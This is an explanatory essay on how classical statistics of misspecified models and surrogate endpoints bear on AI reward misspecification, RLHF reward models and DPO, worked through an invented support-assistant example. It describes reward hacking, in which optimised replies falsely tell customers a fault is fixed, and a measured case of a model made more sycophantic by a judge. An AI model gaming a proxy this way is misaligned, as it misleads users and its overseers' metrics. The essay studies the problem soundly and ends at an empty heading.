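# Classical statistics on proxy objectives and misspecified models, and how far it applies to AI reward misspecification

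## The statistical and machine-learning ideas needed here

Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward developers train an AI system on and the result they want from it. That result is the true objective, or goal, and it is usually expensive or slow to measure. Developers therefore use a measurable quantity in its place, called the proxy objective. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the example of software that drafts clinical notes. Having a physician review every draft costs too much, so developers train the software on scores from a second, cheaper model. Systems trained on a proxy sometimes earn high scores without doing what anyone intended, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking.

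Statisticians studied problems similar to reward misspecification for decades before language models existed. They fitted models they knew to be wrong, judged drugs by early laboratory measurements because data on deaths would take years to collect, and computed estimates from partly corrupted data. Their theorems have explicit premises, so we can check each premise to see how much of the theory still holds when an AI system is trained on an imperfect reward.

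An invented example will help define the terms. A software company runs a support assistant, a language model that answers customers' tickets. The company wants the assistant to solve customers' problems. It counts a problem as solved when the ticket closes without a hand-off to a human and the customer does not write again about the same fault within seven days. Waiting a week to score each reply would make training very slow, so the company uses a judge, a second model that reads each reply and scores it at once. The example is close to real practice, as *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, uses nearly the same pair of measures for a support agent.

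### Estimators, likelihood and KL divergence

Suppose the company follows up ten tickets and finds seven solved. The share of all tickets that the assistant would solve is a parameter, which is fixed and unknown. The seven in ten is a statistic, and another ten tickets could give a different value. *From evidence to understanding* (Hand, 2015) illustrates the distinction with a bent coin. The coin's chance of landing heads is the parameter, and the proportion of heads in a run of tosses is the statistic. An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at a parameter. It is unbiased if its guesses average to the parameter over repeated samples, and consistent if they converge to the parameter as the sample grows.

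Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, defined the likelihood of a parameter value as proportional to the probability of the observed sample if that value were true. For seven solved tickets and three unsolved ones in a given order, a solve rate p has likelihood p⁷(1 − p)³. This is 0.00222 at p = 0.7 and 0.00098 at p = 0.5, so the likelihood of 0.7 is about 2.3 times that of 0.5. This does not mean that 0.7 is 2.3 times as probable, and Fisher coined the separate word to prevent that reading. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value with the greatest likelihood, here 0.7.

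Someone has to choose the form of the model before estimating its parameters. The formula above assumes that every ticket has the same chance of success, independently of the rest. A single outage that produces forty identical tickets would break that assumption. Fisher called the choice of form "specification", treated it as a separate problem from estimation, and left it to the practical statistician, who could test the fit afterwards. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the distribution that produced the data.

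KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its name comes from Kullback and Leibler, whose 1951 paper is among the references in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Kullback Leibler information*. For distributions P and Q over a list of outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

Let P be the observed split of 70% solved and 30% unsolved, and Q an even split. Then KL(P‖Q) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082. The logarithm of the earlier likelihood ratio of 2.3, divided by the ten tickets, is also 0.082. KL divergence is the average log-likelihood that a modeller loses per observation by using Q when the data follow P. Maximising the likelihood therefore means minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model. If the model is misspecified, no member of it matches the truth, but the estimate still converges to the member nearest to the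 truth in KL divergence, as *A Note on Parameter Estimation for Misspecified Regression Models with Heteroskedastic Errors* (2015) recounts.

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric (swapping P and Q above gives 0.087), and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen under P.

### Randomised trials and average treatment effects

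The company now has a new version of the assistant and wants to know whether it solves more problems than the old one. Each ticket i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) if the new version answers it and Yᵢ(0) if the old one does, and the company can observe only one of them. The average treatment effect is the mean of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

Comparing the tickets that happened to go to each version can give an answer with the wrong sign. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a classic medical example in which open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of patients and treatment through a small puncture succeeded in 83%. Yet surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because surgeons had operated mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat by either method.

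A randomised trial removes this problem by assigning treatments at random. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan, 2024) shows that the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes is then an unbiased estimator of the average treatment effect. Its variance is Var[Y(1)]/n₁ + Var[Y(0)]/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. With 1,000 tickets in each group and solve rates near 70%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a one-point improvement would be hard to distinguish from noise. This is part of the appeal of a score that is easy to collect. The definition of the effect also assumes that one ticket's outcome does not depend on which version answered another ticket, and that "the new version" means one definite thing.

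A trial gives one average treatment effect for each outcome the company records, such as the judge's score and solved problems. Randomisation makes both estimates sound, but they can still disagree. Teams usually validate a judge by checking that its ratings match human ratings of single replies, but Schultzberg argues that a team cannot learn from such agreement whether a change in the score predicts a change in the outcome.

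### Rewards, preferences and the exponential tilt

A policy is the probability distribution over an AI system's outputs. For each ticket, it assigns a probability to every reply the assistant might write. The base policy, π₀, is the policy before optimisation. A reward is a function r that gives each reply a number.

The company's judge is a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to score outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, explain why those judgements usually take the form of comparisons: people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The standard model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, makes the probability that a rater prefers reply y to reply y′ depend only on the gap between their scores:

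P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)])).

Suppose the assistant has two possible replies to a support ticket. The careful reply asks for a log file and walks the customer through a repair. The reassuring reply warmly says that the fault is now fixed. Raters see only the text, and they prefer the reassuring reply in 73 of 100 comparisons. The fitted difference in reward is ln(73/27), or about 1. Rewards of 0 and 1 fit as well as rewards of 50 and 51, because comparisons identify only differences in reward. We use 0 for the careful reply and 1 for the reassuring one.

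Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, with a logistic loss. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that minimising this loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the raters' observed choices and the model's predicted ones. The calculation in the ten-ticket example therefore also applies to reward modelling.

The next step changes the policy so that it earns more reward. An unrestrained policy may drift far from the base and exploit the reward model's weaknesses, as Liu and colleagues warn, so developers subtract a penalty for distance. KL-penalised optimisation looks for the policy μ that maximises

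E_μ[r] − (1/β) KL(μ‖π₀),

where E_μ[r] is the average reward under μ and β is the optimisation pressure. Conventions clash on this point. Liu and colleagues write the weight on the penalty as τ and later rename it β, so their β is the reciprocal of the pressure. The solution is the exponential tilt,

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z,

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one line of algebra. Substituting the definition of π_β turns the objective into (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(μ‖π_β). The first term does not depend on μ, and the second costs nothing only when μ equals π_β.

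Suppose the base policy gives a careful reply 90% of the time, which solves 75% of problems, and a reassuring reply 10% of the time, which solves 25%. At β = 2, the careful reply has weight 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and the reassuring reply has weight 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739. The probability of the reassuring reply is therefore 0.739 / (0.9 + 0.739) ≈ 45%.

| Pressure β | Reassuring replies | Mean judge's score | Problems solved | KL from base policy |
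| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 | 70% | 0 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.45 | 52% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.86 | 32% | 1.58 |

The penalised objective at β = 2 is 0.25 for the tilt, 0.10 for the unchanged base policy, and −0.15 for a policy that always reassures, so the optimiser has worked correctly. A trial comparing the β = 2 assistant with the base would show average treatment effects of +0.35 on the judge's score and about −18 percentage points on the share of problems solved.

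Some measured results are at least as bad as the invented numbers. Dandapanthula and colleagues gave a language model trivia questions from a user who had just said they believed a wrong answer, and allowed it only two replies, the correct answer and the user's. The model erred on 3.1% of the questions. Tilting it towards the scores of a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, at β = 4, raised the error rate to 37.7%.

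They could compute that tilt exactly because there were only two replies. Training on full-length text only approximates it, so *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the tilt as an idealised form of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Even in the ideal case, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes, the tilt only reweights replies that the base policy can already produce, so a reply with zero probability stays at zero at any pressure. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it again in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

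### Three errors and three literatures

The support assistant failed because its reward model had the wrong target. The model reproduced the raters' preferences between the two replies almost perfectly, but the raters were judging how a reply reads. A million more comparisons would have given the same gap of 1.

A misspecified model is a different fault. Suppose there is a third reply, a bare link to the manual, and raters prefer the careful reply to it 73% of the time. That is another score gap of 1, so the reassuring reply should score 2 above the link, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters will prefer it to the link 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, no set of three scores can match all three rates. The model would be misspecified even if raters could tell perfectly which replies solve problems.

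The data can also be wrong even when the model and the target are right. For example, a tenth of the comparisons might come from a contractor's script that always clicks on the left-hand reply. Or every label might be correct but cover replies that the base policy writes often, while the optimised policy favours replies that nobody has checked. Dandapanthula and colleagues ran into the second problem when they tried to correct their judge with true labels on answers drawn from the base model. About 97% of those answers were correct, and they were not the ones the judge overrated. After 256 labels, the optimised model's error was still above 33%.

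Using a more flexible model can correct misspecification, but it can't make up for missing outcomes or unchecked replies. More data from the same source fixes none of these three faults, because it only reduces sampling error.

Each error has its own statistical literature. According to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), Huber began the study of maximum likelihood in misspecified models in 1967, and White worked out the details of inference in 1982. Research on surrogate endpoints deals with the wrong target. In a clinical trial, these are outcomes that can be measured earlier or more cheaply than the ones that matter to patients, and are used in their place. The founding paper is Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), which *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) still cites. Two lines of work address wrong data, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann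 trace both in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). Robust statistics took up contamination with Huber's 1964 model, in which a share of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation seeks the decision that does best under the worst distribution in a chosen collection, called the ambiguity set. It goes back to Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

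To decide whether a result from any of these literatures applies to AI training, we state the classical result, list its premises, and check which of them hold for a learned reward under optimisation. The difference in means applies almost unchanged, because the company can assign tickets at random, freeze both versions during the trial, and watch for customers who share fixes with one another.

The consistency of maximum likelihood is less dependable here. It means that the fitted scores converge to the true ones, provided that the Bradley–Terry form is right and the comparisons represent the replies on which the company will rely. Both assumptions can fail before optimisation starts, and optimisation then makes the second less likely to hold. Liu and colleagues observe that classical ranking models compare a fixed collection of items with static scores, whereas language-model training generates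 replies as it proceeds. In the support example, a mistake that affects one reply in ten before optimisation affects nearly half of them at a pressure of 2.

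## What an estimator finds when its model is wrong

When a model is misspecified, the maximum-likelihood estimate usually converges to the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true one in KL divergence, called the pseudo-true parameter. This value depends on where the data came from, so a misspecified reward model fitted to one set of outputs may not be the best fit for the other outputs it is used to choose.

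White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first asking, independently, what happens to consistency when the model is wrong. Berk took a Bayesian approach and mentioned the interpretation in terms of KL divergence only in passing. Huber gave very general conditions under which the estimate converges to a well-defined limit. White made the KL interpretation central, and supplied tests for misspecification and standard errors that remain valid when the model is wrong.

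### Convergence to the pseudo-true parameter

Let g be the distribution that produced the data and let f_θ be the model's distribution at parameter value θ. Maximum likelihood picks the θ with the highest average log-likelihood, (1/n) Σ ln f_θ(Xᵢ). For any fixed θ this is an average of independent terms, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expectation under g, E_g[ln f_θ(X)]. The definition of KL divergence gives

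KL(g‖f_θ) = E_g[ln g(X)] − E_g[ln f_θ(X)].

The first term on the right does not involve θ, so the θ that maximises the limiting log-likelihood also minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model. This θ is the pseudo-true parameter, θ*.

The law of large numbers applies at each fixed θ, but the estimate maximises over all θ, so a full proof needs more conditions. Roughly, the average log-likelihood must converge to its limit uniformly in θ, and the limit must have a unique maximiser. The argument does not require g to belong to the model. If g does belong, the smallest KL divergence is zero, θ* is the true parameter, and the result reduces to ordinary consistency.

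### The same model fitted to different data

Suppose the value of a support reply to the customer depends only on its length, and a reply of x hundred words has value r(x) = 4x − x². Value rises to a peak of 4 at 200 words, falls to 0 at 400 words, and reaches −60 at 1,000. The company doesn't know this formula. It measures r exactly on a sample of replies and fits a straight line by least squares, which gives the same line as maximum likelihood for a model with a straight-line mean and normal errors of constant variance.

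Let the sampled lengths be uniform on an interval [a, b] with midpoint m, and write x = m + u. Then

r(x) = (4m − m²) + (4 − 2m)u − u².

Since u is symmetric around zero, u² is uncorrelated with u, so the best slope is 4 − 2m, or 4 − (a + b). The table shows the fitted line for three ranges, its R² (the share of the variation in r that the line accounts for), and what happens if the company uses the line to choose the best length between 0 and 1,000 words.

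| Lengths sampled | Fitted line | R² | Length chosen | True value there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x from 0 to 1 | 0.17 + 3x | 0.993 | x = 10 | −60 |
| x from 0 to 3 | 1.50 + x | 0.625 | x = 10 | −60 |
| x from 2 to 4 | 8.67 − 2x | 0.938 | x = 0 | 0 |

The slope is +3 on short replies and −2 on long ones, for the same customers and the same model. The best-fitting line, the one for short replies, leads to one of the two worst choices. It is never off by more than 0.17 on replies of up to 100 words, and testing it on new replies in that range would confirm its R² of 0.993. At 1,000 words, it predicts a value of about 30. Collecting a million more short replies would only make the slope estimate of 3 more precise.

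Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, prove the general result for least squares, that the slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true mean is nonlinear. Two studies can therefore fit the same model to the same variables, get different slopes, and both be right about their own populations. Buja and colleagues also point out that a model is more likely to look well specified over a narrow range of inputs. In the reply example, the variance that the line misses grows with the fourth power of the range. If each measurement had noise with a standard deviation of 1, the company would need about 1,400 replies of up to 100 words for an 80% chance of detecting the curve. With replies of up to 400 words, it would need about 1/256 as many.

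A sequel, *Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016), turns this dependence into a definition. It calls a fitted quantity well specified if it does not change when the distribution of the inputs changes. This suggests a simple check: refit the model on parts of the data. The slope is 3.5 on replies of 0 to 50 words and 2.5 on replies of 50 to 100 words, so refitting reveals the misspecification even within the short replies, while R² does not. The check works only if the function already bends within the sample. If value had been exactly linear up to 100 words and collapsed afterwards, refitting on short replies would not have revealed the collapse.

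### The sandwich variance

Even when the limit is acceptable, the usual standard errors may be wrong. Write sᵢ(θ) for the derivative of ln f_θ(Xᵢ) with respect to θ, called the score. The scores sum to zero at the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, because the log-likelihood is flat at its peak. Expanding that sum around θ* gives

0 ≈ Σ sᵢ(θ*) + (θ̂ − θ*) Σ sᵢ′(θ*),

which rearranges to

√n (θ̂ − θ*) ≈ [Σ sᵢ(θ*) / √n] / [−Σ sᵢ′(θ*) / n].

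The scores at θ* have mean zero because θ* is the peak of the expected log-likelihood. By the central limit theorem, the numerator is then approximately normal with variance B = Var[s(θ*)]. The denominator converges to A = −E[s′(θ*)], which measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at its peak. The variance of √n (θ̂ − θ*) is therefore B/A². With several parameters, A and B are matrices and the variance is A⁻¹BA⁻¹. Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, gives this derivation in different notation and explains that the variance is called a "sandwich" because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹.

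When the model is correct, A equals B, and the sandwich reduces to A⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information. This shorter formula is the usual one, but it can be far off when the model is wrong. Suppose an analyst models observations as normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, but their actual variance is 4. The score is x − θ and its derivative is −1, so A = 1 and B = 4. The sample mean still converges to the true mean. But the usual 95% interval extends 1.96/√n either side of it, while the estimate's actual standard deviation is 2/√n. The interval therefore extends only 0.98 standard deviations each way and covers the true mean about 67% of the time. The sandwich formula gives the correct variance, 4/n. In practice, the analyst estimates A and B by averaging over the sample.

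In regression, the sandwich also accounts for variation that comes from which inputs are sampled. The reply values in the example contain no noise, yet the fitted slope varies between samples because each sample contains different lengths. For 100 replies of up to 100 words, the sandwich standard error of the slope is 0.032, while the textbook formula gives 0.026 because it treats the curve as random noise with constant variance. Buja and colleagues show that White's formula remains correct here for large samples. They say this is much less well known than the formula's correctness under unequal error variances.

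The sandwich correction can raise or lower a standard error. Buja and colleagues regressed the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on income, vacancy and land use. For the percentage of industrial property, the correction raised the standard error from 0.32 to 0.59. This cut the t-value from 2.8 to 1.5, so the coefficient was no longer significant. For median income, it lowered the standard error from 0.19 to 0.11. The researchers also computed bootstrap standard errors by repeatedly drawing whole tracts with replacement and refitting the regression. These were within 6% of the sandwich standard errors for every coefficient.

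The formula is a large-sample approximation. It can be inefficient when the model is right, and Buja and colleagues warn that it is very sensitive to outlying observations. The basic version also needs independent observations, so it would fail if an outage produced forty identical tickets. The derivation assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, but a neural reward model may have far more parameters than the company has comparisons. In that case the estimated B cannot have full rank, and A has no inverse because many different settings of the weights give the same scores. An analyst could still use the sandwich for a small model, such as one score for each of twenty assistants.

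### White's information matrix test

White also used the equality of A and B to test whether the model is correct. The test computes sᵢ² + sᵢ′ for each observation at the estimate. The expectation of these numbers is B − A, so they average to roughly zero if the model is correct. The test divides the average by its standard error and rejects the model if the result is too far from zero. With several parameters, it does the same for the entries of the matrix B − A and combines them into one statistic.

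In the example with variance 4, the average is the sample variance minus 1, or about 3. Under the model, its standard error with 100 observations would be √(2/100) ≈ 0.14. The average is more than twenty standard errors from zero, so the test rejects the model.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. If a fair coin toss is recorded as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, the variance is 1, so A = B and the test finds nothing, although the data look nothing like a normal distribution. The usual interval for the mean is still valid here, because the test detects misspecification that makes standard errors wrong. Other diagnostics can also miss misspecification. Buja and colleagues cite 1996 results by Mammen which imply that in a regression with many inputs, the residuals tend to look the way the model assumes, whatever the true errors are. Inspecting residuals may therefore be a poor way to validate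 a very flexible reward model.

### Freedman's objection and the case for projections

Freedman (2006), in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”*, thought the sandwich estimator had been oversold. He argued that if a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, and the correction hardly matters. If the model is badly wrong, the correction may fix the variance but not the bias, and the parameters are probably meaningless except as descriptions of the data. The reply example illustrates his complaint. The company can report a slope of 3 from 100 short replies, with a valid 95% interval of about ±0.06, and it will still send customers 1,000-word replies.

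*Two faces of misspecification in maximum likelihood*, a post on the blog of the statistical software company Stata, simulated yes/no outcomes whose hidden error had a spread that varied with the inputs. It then fitted a probit model, which assumes a constant spread. The true average effect of one continuous input was −0.210, but the probit estimate was −0.099. Across 2,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 observations each, a 5% test with robust standard errors rejected the true effect every time. The same fits did well on an input with four discrete levels, where they estimated an effect of −0.193 against a true effect of −0.190, and the test rejected the truth in 6% of datasets. A misspecified model can therefore estimate one effect accurately and another at about half its true size, and robust standard errors do not show which estimate is wrong.

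Some wrong models still estimate the quantity the analyst wants. In another example in Stata's post, a Poisson model, which is designed for counts, recovers the mean of a continuous outcome because its formula for the mean is right and only the rest of the distribution is wrong. *Estimation, Inference and Specification Analysis* (White, 1996) gives general conditions under which this happens.

Statisticians who defend misspecified models call the fitted model a projection of the truth, meaning its best approximation within the chosen family. Buja and colleagues distinguish whether a quantity is defined from whether it is useful, and note that an analyst may knowingly keep a misspecified model because it is easy to interpret. According to *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018), one proper use of such a model is to make predictions for a population rather than at fixed values of the inputs. Grünwald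 and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, add that for normal linear models the member nearest the truth in KL divergence also has the smallest average squared prediction error, and its variance parameter equals that error. The line fitted on [0, 1] has a typical error of 0.07, which is adequate if the company only wants to forecast the value of next month's short replies.

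The objection does not apply to randomised trials. There the input takes only two values, old version or new version, so a straight line fits any function of it exactly. The slope is the difference in mean outcomes and does not depend on how many tickets go to each version. For large samples, the sandwich formula reduces to the trial variance Var[Y(1)]/n₁ + Var[Y(0)]/n₀.

I think the central question in the dispute is whether anyone uses the fitted model to change the inputs. Optimisation does, and the reply example shows how much change is tolerable. Suppose the base policy writes replies whose lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 words. The least-squares line on those replies is 0.5 + 2x. When the line is used as the reward in an exponential tilt, reply lengths still follow an exponential distribution, but their mean becomes 50/(1 − β) words for any pressure β below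 1.

| Pressure β | Mean length | Mean score on the line | Mean true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 words | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 words | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 200 words | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 500 words | 10.5 | −30 |

A little optimisation against the fitted reward raises the true value on average, however wrong the linear model is. When β is close to zero, the mean of any quantity under the tilt changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the base policy. Least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the fitted values, so the covariance of the true value with the fitted reward equals the variance of the fitted reward. The mean true value and the mean fitted reward therefore start to rise at the same rate.

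The first small step of optimisation is guaranteed to go in the right direction only if the true values were measured on outputs from the base policy and the model was fitted by least squares with an intercept. A judge trained on raters who prefer reassuring replies meets neither condition, so even that step can go in the wrong direction. When both conditions hold, the guarantee still covers only the first step. At β = 0.75, the assistant is already worse than it was before optimisation, although its score has tripled.

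### Bayesian learning without a correct hypothesis

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data to get the posterior. The posterior only divides belief among the hypotheses in the prior, so it cannot express that they are all wrong. Keeping track of uncertainty in this way therefore does not protect against a wrong model or ensure that the learner stays uncertain when no hypothesis fits.

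Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that may contain several parameter values. He also gave an example in which the posterior never settles on any distribution over that set. This can happen with a fair coin if the learner considers only two hypotheses, a 0.25 chance of heads and a 0.75 chance, and gives them equal prior probability. Both have a KL divergence of 0.144 from the truth, so they are equally wrong.

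A head is three times as likely under a heads probability of 0.75 as under 0.25, and the reverse holds for a tail. Each toss therefore moves the log-odds between the hypotheses up or down by ln 3, and after n tosses they equal (heads − tails) × ln 3. Because the coin is fair, this random walk has no drift, but its typical distance from zero grows in proportion to √n. After 100 tosses the average gap between heads and tails is about 8, which gives odds of 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. The probability that one hypothesis has a posterior above 99% is 62% after 100 tosses and 96% after 10,000. The walk also returns to zero infinitely often, so a learner who continues will switch endlessly between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

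Before the first toss, this learner predicted heads with probability 0.5, which is the average of the two hypotheses and also the coin's true probability, and the data then made its predictions worse. If the learner had given the fair-coin hypothesis a prior probability of even one in a million, that hypothesis would have gained an average of 0.144 in log-likelihood per toss over either rival, and about 100 tosses would have offset the small prior.

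Ties like this are unusual. If the coin's true chance of heads were 0.6, the hypothesis of 0.75 would be nearer and the posterior would converge to it. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions for the posterior to converge to a single point and finds that it does so for exponential models, a large class of standard distributions, under mild assumptions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend the result to much larger models and show that the posterior concentrates near the points with the smallest KL divergence.

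Those theorems need stronger conditions than the ones for correct models, and Grünwald and van Ommen (*Bayesian Analysis*, 2017) found that an ordinary regression can violate those conditions. In their main experiment, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of four inputs, plus noise. The learner considers linear models with 0 to 50 inputs, or up to 100 in a second version, and every model assumes constant noise. For half of the observations, chosen by coin toss, all inputs and the outcome are exactly zero. These easy points lie exactly on the true regression line, with no noise, so the constant-noise assumption is false. The four-input model still contains the correct regression function and is the nearest to the true distribution in KL divergence.

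When the noise was constant, the standard posterior performed excellently. With the easy points added, it moved towards models with far too many inputs, predicted badly, and was overconfident. It recovered at very large sample sizes, but needed much more data with 100 possible inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover if the number of inputs had no upper limit. They do not prove this for regression, though Grünwald and Langford proved a similar failure in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem.

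This happens because a posterior predicts with a mixture of models, and a mixture can fit better than any of its members. Many overfitted regressions agree where all the inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere. Their mixture therefore predicts a narrow range of outcomes at those points and a wide range elsewhere, which imitates the uneven noise that no single model can represent. This improves the likelihood, so Bayesian updating favors these regressions even though the regression function their mixture produces gets worse.

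Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. The result is often called a tempered posterior. It is an exponential tilt, with the prior as the base policy, the log-likelihood as the reward and η as the optimisation pressure. Lowering η corresponds to optimising less hard against a reward one doesn't fully trust.

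η is hard to choose. Ordinary Bayesian methods for learning it select values near 1, because they have the same weakness that η is supposed to correct. For each candidate η, Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm goes through the data in order. At each step it forms the tempered posterior from the earlier observations and records the average log-loss on the next observation when the prediction comes from a single parameter value drawn at random from that posterior. It then selects the η with the smallest total loss. Scoring single draws removes the advantage of mixing predictions, so a posterior spread over conflicting models scores poorly. In one illustration with 100 observations, the algorithm selected η ≈ 0.4. In the main experiment it needed about twice as many observations as it did with constant noise, as expected if half of them carry almost no information.

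Grünwald and van Ommen describe their test case as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. Tempering also can't add a hypothesis that the model lacks. With the fair coin, the typical odds after 100 tosses are 6,561 to 1 without tempering and about 2.4 to 1 with η = 0.1. But the random walk in the log odds keeps spreading, and after 10,000 tosses the tempered learner is as overconfident as the ordinary one was after 100.

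In all of these cases the data come from a fixed source. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies learners whose own actions generate the data, and notes that their actions sometimes fail to converge. The straight-line model of reply length gives a simple non-Bayesian example. Suppose the company samples replies in a narrow band around its current length m, fits a line, changes the length by s times the slope, and repeats with fresh data. The slope is 4 − 2m, so each round multiplies the distance from the ideal length of 200 words by 1 − 2s. With s = 0.25, the distance halves every round, and the company approaches the best length even though its model is always wrong. With s = 1 and a start at 50 words, the length alternates between 50 and 350 words forever. With any larger s, it moves further from the best length every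 round.

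## Reward models fitted to human preferences under wrong assumptions

White's theorem applies directly to a reward model that gives each reply its own score, if raters make their comparisons independently. The model's Bradley–Terry likelihood has a single peak if the comparisons link all the replies and raters don't all agree on any pair. The fitted scores converge to their pseudo-true values, and each pair counts in proportion to how often raters compared it.

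These weights matter when no set of scores fits. In the earlier example with three replies, raters preferred the reassuring reply to a bare link only 60% of the time, although their other choices implied 88%. The table shows three reward models fitted to unlimited comparisons from these raters. The last column shows the result of applying the exponential tilt at β = 2 to the earlier base policy.

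| Comparisons in the data | Fitted score gap, reassuring minus careful | Reassuring replies at β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost none between reassuring and link | 0.99 | 45% |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.46 | 22% |
| Almost all between reassuring and link | 0.20 | 14% |

The number of comparisons involving links changes the assistant's share of reassuring replies by a factor of three, even though the assistant never writes a bare link.

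### Direct preference optimisation as a misspecified estimator

In two-stage training, developers fit a reward model and then optimise the policy against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts by solving the exponential tilt for the reward:

r(y) = (1/β) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] + (1/β) ln Z.

Any policy π therefore has an implicit reward, the reward for which π would be the optimal tilt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so the ln Z term cancels and the probability of each human choice depends only on π and π₀. DPO picks the policy that makes the observed choices most likely.

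If the policy can represent every possible distribution over replies, DPO and two-stage training have the same solution. But a language model has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and replies, so it can express only a small subset of all rewards. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove what happens then. Suppose that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward r*, and that n(a, a′) counts the comparisons between replies a and a′. With unlimited data, DPO finds the implicit reward r that minimises

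Σ n(a, a′) KL(p*(a, a′) ‖ p_r(a, a′)),

where p* and p_r are the choice probabilities under r* and r. This is the pseudo-true parameter again, with the comparison counts as weights. If the policy class can express r*, the minimum is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise they help determine which policy comes out.

The example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At θ = 0, the base policy, all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are θ/β, −θ/β and 0, and no θ makes these match the true rewards.

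If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO fits their true gap of 1 by setting θ = β. (Gopalan and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of the pressure.) At β = 0.5, the probability of response 2, the best one, falls from 33% to 19%. The average reward becomes

(e^0.5 + 2e^−0.5) / (1 + e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.88.

The table compares this with other datasets at the same pressure. Its last column subtracts the KL penalty, which gives the quantity both methods are supposed to maximise.

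| Training | θ | Average reward | After the KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base policy) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs 1–3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DPO, almost all pairs 1–2 | −0.25 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| DPO, almost all pairs 2–3 | −1.00 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.21 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Two-stage, exact reward | −0.33 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

When pair 2–3 dominates the data, the policy moves in the right direction but much too far, and it scores lower on the penalised objective than the base policy.

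The failure needs lopsided data. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when pair 1–3 makes up more than about 65% of the comparisons. A one-parameter policy is also much simpler than a language model, and the general analysis covers only weak pressure, where implicit rewards are nearly linear in the model's weights. Still, some common explanations of why DPO fails can't account for this failure, because the labels are unlimited and follow the assumed model exactly, the optimiser finds the true minimum, and the base policy gives each response a probability of one third.

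### AuxDPO

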